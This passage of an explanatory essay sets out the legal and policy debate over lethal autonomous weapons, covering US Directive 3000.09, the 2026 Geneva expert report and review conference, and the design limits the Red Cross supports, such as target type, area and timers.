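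Asaro has a good reply to people who expect machines to make fewer mistakes. If a program can tell civilians from fighters better than soldiers can, an army can use it to advise soldiers rather than replace them. He also argues that having a person at the screen isn't enough, because someone with little training who approves a list of targets under time pressure may be no better than an automaton. The Patriot crews had about a minute and very little information, so by his standard their approval added little human judgement.

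The advisory role works less well when a missile is seconds away or the radio link has failed. The comparison with a trial is also weaker than it looks, because enemy soldiers get no hearing from human attackers either. An artillery crew may lawfully shell a trench without considering each man in it. Asaro wants an informed human decision about the lives at stake in every use of force, and a minefield could not meet that standard. He believes existing law already implies this requirement, but wants a treaty to make it explicit.

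### The view that only results count

Sharp, who advocates weapons with brain-like chips, thinks a machine may do the legal analysis before an attack. On this view, an attack is lawful if a reasonable commander could have ordered it on the same information, whether a person or a machine picked the target. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman add that a ban could be ethically questionable, because some of these weapons may be precise enough to spare civilians.

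The wording of Additional Protocol I makes Sharp's position harder to defend. Article 57 places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which in 1977 could only have meant people. Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, the rules likewise bind people, not weapons, so a weapon need not make legal determinations.

Neither text specifies when the person must judge. An officer might decide at dawn that a valley will contain only enemy tanks until noon, and launch a weapon that selects one at eleven. She has planned an attack and judged its likely effects, although she never considered that particular tank or its crew. Many governments accept some version of this, but they disagree about how far in advance she may judge and how closely she must limit the weapon afterwards.

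### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy is set by Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 text requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

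It also does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions within one weapon, and that computers might perform some functions better than people. An officer could therefore satisfy the requirement by choosing a suitable place and time for the weapon, though she could also satisfy it on paper with little thought.

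Other parts of the 2023 text give engineers more to work with:

- The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further instructions.
- Testers must show that it works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against fast attacks are exempt if they target only equipment and an operator supervises them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

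The rules for the armed vehicle at the edge of the town depend on its category. If the army had classed it as semi-autonomous, so that it could attack only targets an operator had selected, it would have to stop selecting new targets when its radio link failed. If senior officials had approved it as an autonomous weapon, losing the link would not by itself require it to stop.

These requirements are serious, but the Pentagon set them for itself and can change them. Governments that want a treaty are asking for limits that no defence ministry can change on its own.

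### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the parties asked a group of government experts in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the instrument would be binding. The experts officially adopted their report on 4 September 2026, but they actually did so the next morning, after the chair had proposed stopping the clock.

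In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari examines the wording of paragraph 25, which describes the weapons. Such a system combines one or more weapons with technological components "operating together". It can find, choose and attack a target, with fatal results, without a human operator intervening.

Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. That excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said the new phrase means the same thing. Sari doubts this, because different sensors in a modern network may find the target at different times. A company that builds a camera could unknowingly build part of an autonomous weapon, and states might have to give the camera a legal review.

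The chair told the review conference's preparatory committee that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict. His remarks appear in an unofficial machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report also specifies how people exercise that control, which Italy says may be direct or indirect.

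Delegates argued a good deal about the order of those words. A November 2024 draft used "human control and judgement" (Digital Watch Observatory, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). By December 2025 the phrase was "human judgement and control" (CCW GGE on LAWS, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, 2025). In the final week it became "control and human judgement".

The debate in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-generated transcript, shows why the wording mattered. Israel objected that the older wording seemed to require people to control the weapon continuously while it operated. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. A boundary programmed into the weapon can more easily count as control if "human" applies only to judgement. Bangladesh worried that indirect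 control could make the human role remote or merely procedural.

Singapore opposed an edit under which people would have remained able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. It said that incoming missiles leave an air-defence crew only seconds. This objection is fair for a ship at sea, but it barely applies to a vehicle that could wait beside a road for hours. On the last day, Turkey stated for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control, according to the United Nations transcript.

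The International Committee of the Red Cross told the experts that people must control a weapon's *effects* in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them, but that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Control over effects is a more useful standard for an engineer than "appropriate" judgement, because tests can provide evidence about effects.

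Late changes weakened the text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer refers to ethics, to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The chair said it still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement preserves some of what "predictability" meant, but leaves reviewers with fewer explicit standards to apply to manufacturers.

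### The November conference and who wanted what

The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 after talks that ran past four in the morning. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week. The experts received a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. According to A News, they are to recommend its legal form in 2028. It could be a binding protocol or something weaker.

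Russia had told the preparatory committee that existing law is sufficient and that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions. It expects these weapons to bring large advantages. It called human control important, but wants each state to choose what form that control takes.

The United States viewed the September text more favourably and praised its paragraphs on control and human judgement. It wanted more years of expert work, on questions such as when to review a modified weapon, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both governments prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that Washington sought flexibility in the language on human judgement. So both governments object to other states deciding how much human judgement or control is enough, but neither claims that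 it is unnecessary.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal treaty negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would not resolve the open issues. Support had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating, and by November the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95. LB.ua, relaying The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, which is notable for a country at war. Despite this support, the consensus rule allowed a few objections to block the proposal.

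The Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate binding rules. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. It also pointed to an October United Nations resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument, according to A News. That resolution offers a possible way around the consensus rule, since campaigners have suggested moving the talks to the General Assembly. However, a treaty made there without the main military powers would not bind them.

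### What a designer would have to build

The ICRC (2026) would also limit autonomous weapons to attacking military objectives *by nature*. A tank is a military objective wherever it stands, so a weapon that attacks tanks mainly has to recognise them. A house becomes a military objective when soldiers fire from it and may stop being one when they leave, so a weapon that attacks houses has to determine how people are using them at the time.

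This, together with limits on area, time and the number of attacks, would give a designer a fairly ordinary engineering job. The table lists limits that the Red Cross has supported, with one way to implement each.

| Limit | What the designer builds | What the officer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | A recogniser for a few kinds of military equipment, with no profile for people | Whether attacking such equipment here is worth the risk to civilians |
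| Area | A boundary outside which the weapon cannot attack | Who lives inside it, and who might enter |
| Duration | A timer that disarms the weapon | How long her information will stay true |
| Number of attacks | A counter that disarms it | How much harm the whole mission might do |
| Predictability | Software that stays as it was when tested | Whether today's conditions resemble the tests |

The timer does more than it seems to. Suppose civilians come down a road at random, at an average rate of λ an hour. The chance that none appears in *t* hours is:

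P = e^(−λt)

If an average of two civilians an hour use the road, a weapon armed for six minutes has an 82 percent chance of meeting none. The chance falls to 14 percent over one hour and to about 3 in 10,000 over four hours. The shorter period is safer because civilians have less time to arrive after the officer judges the road empty, even though the weapon is no better at recognising them. Real civilians do not arrive independently of one another. Shelling may send a whole street out at once, so she would need a wider margin than the formula gives.

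Predictability is harder to build, especially into the adaptive weapons that Sharp and Giordano describe. France said the subjects missing from the September report included limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters and legal reviews of modified systems. The ICRC had linked the draft's predictability clause to the ban on indiscriminate attacks, because an attacker cannot limit effects she cannot foresee.

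States also disagree about whether such limits are compulsory. Canada did not regard the measures in the draft as cumulative obligations. The Red Cross insisted that all of them apply to every autonomous weapon, although the details would vary, and noted that the draft set no maximum area or time. A cautious designer would build in every limit and let the army choose the settings.

How well limits like these protect people depends on how well someone sets them. Suppose the roadside vehicle may attack only tanks, for six minutes, on one stretch of road. It would not target the man with the rifle. But if he were bandaging the wounded person beside a tank, it could fire at the tank and kill them both without breaking any of its limits. A designer could add a sensor that stops the vehicle from firing when people are close. Otherwise, the officer has to account for people near the tanks before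 she starts the timer.
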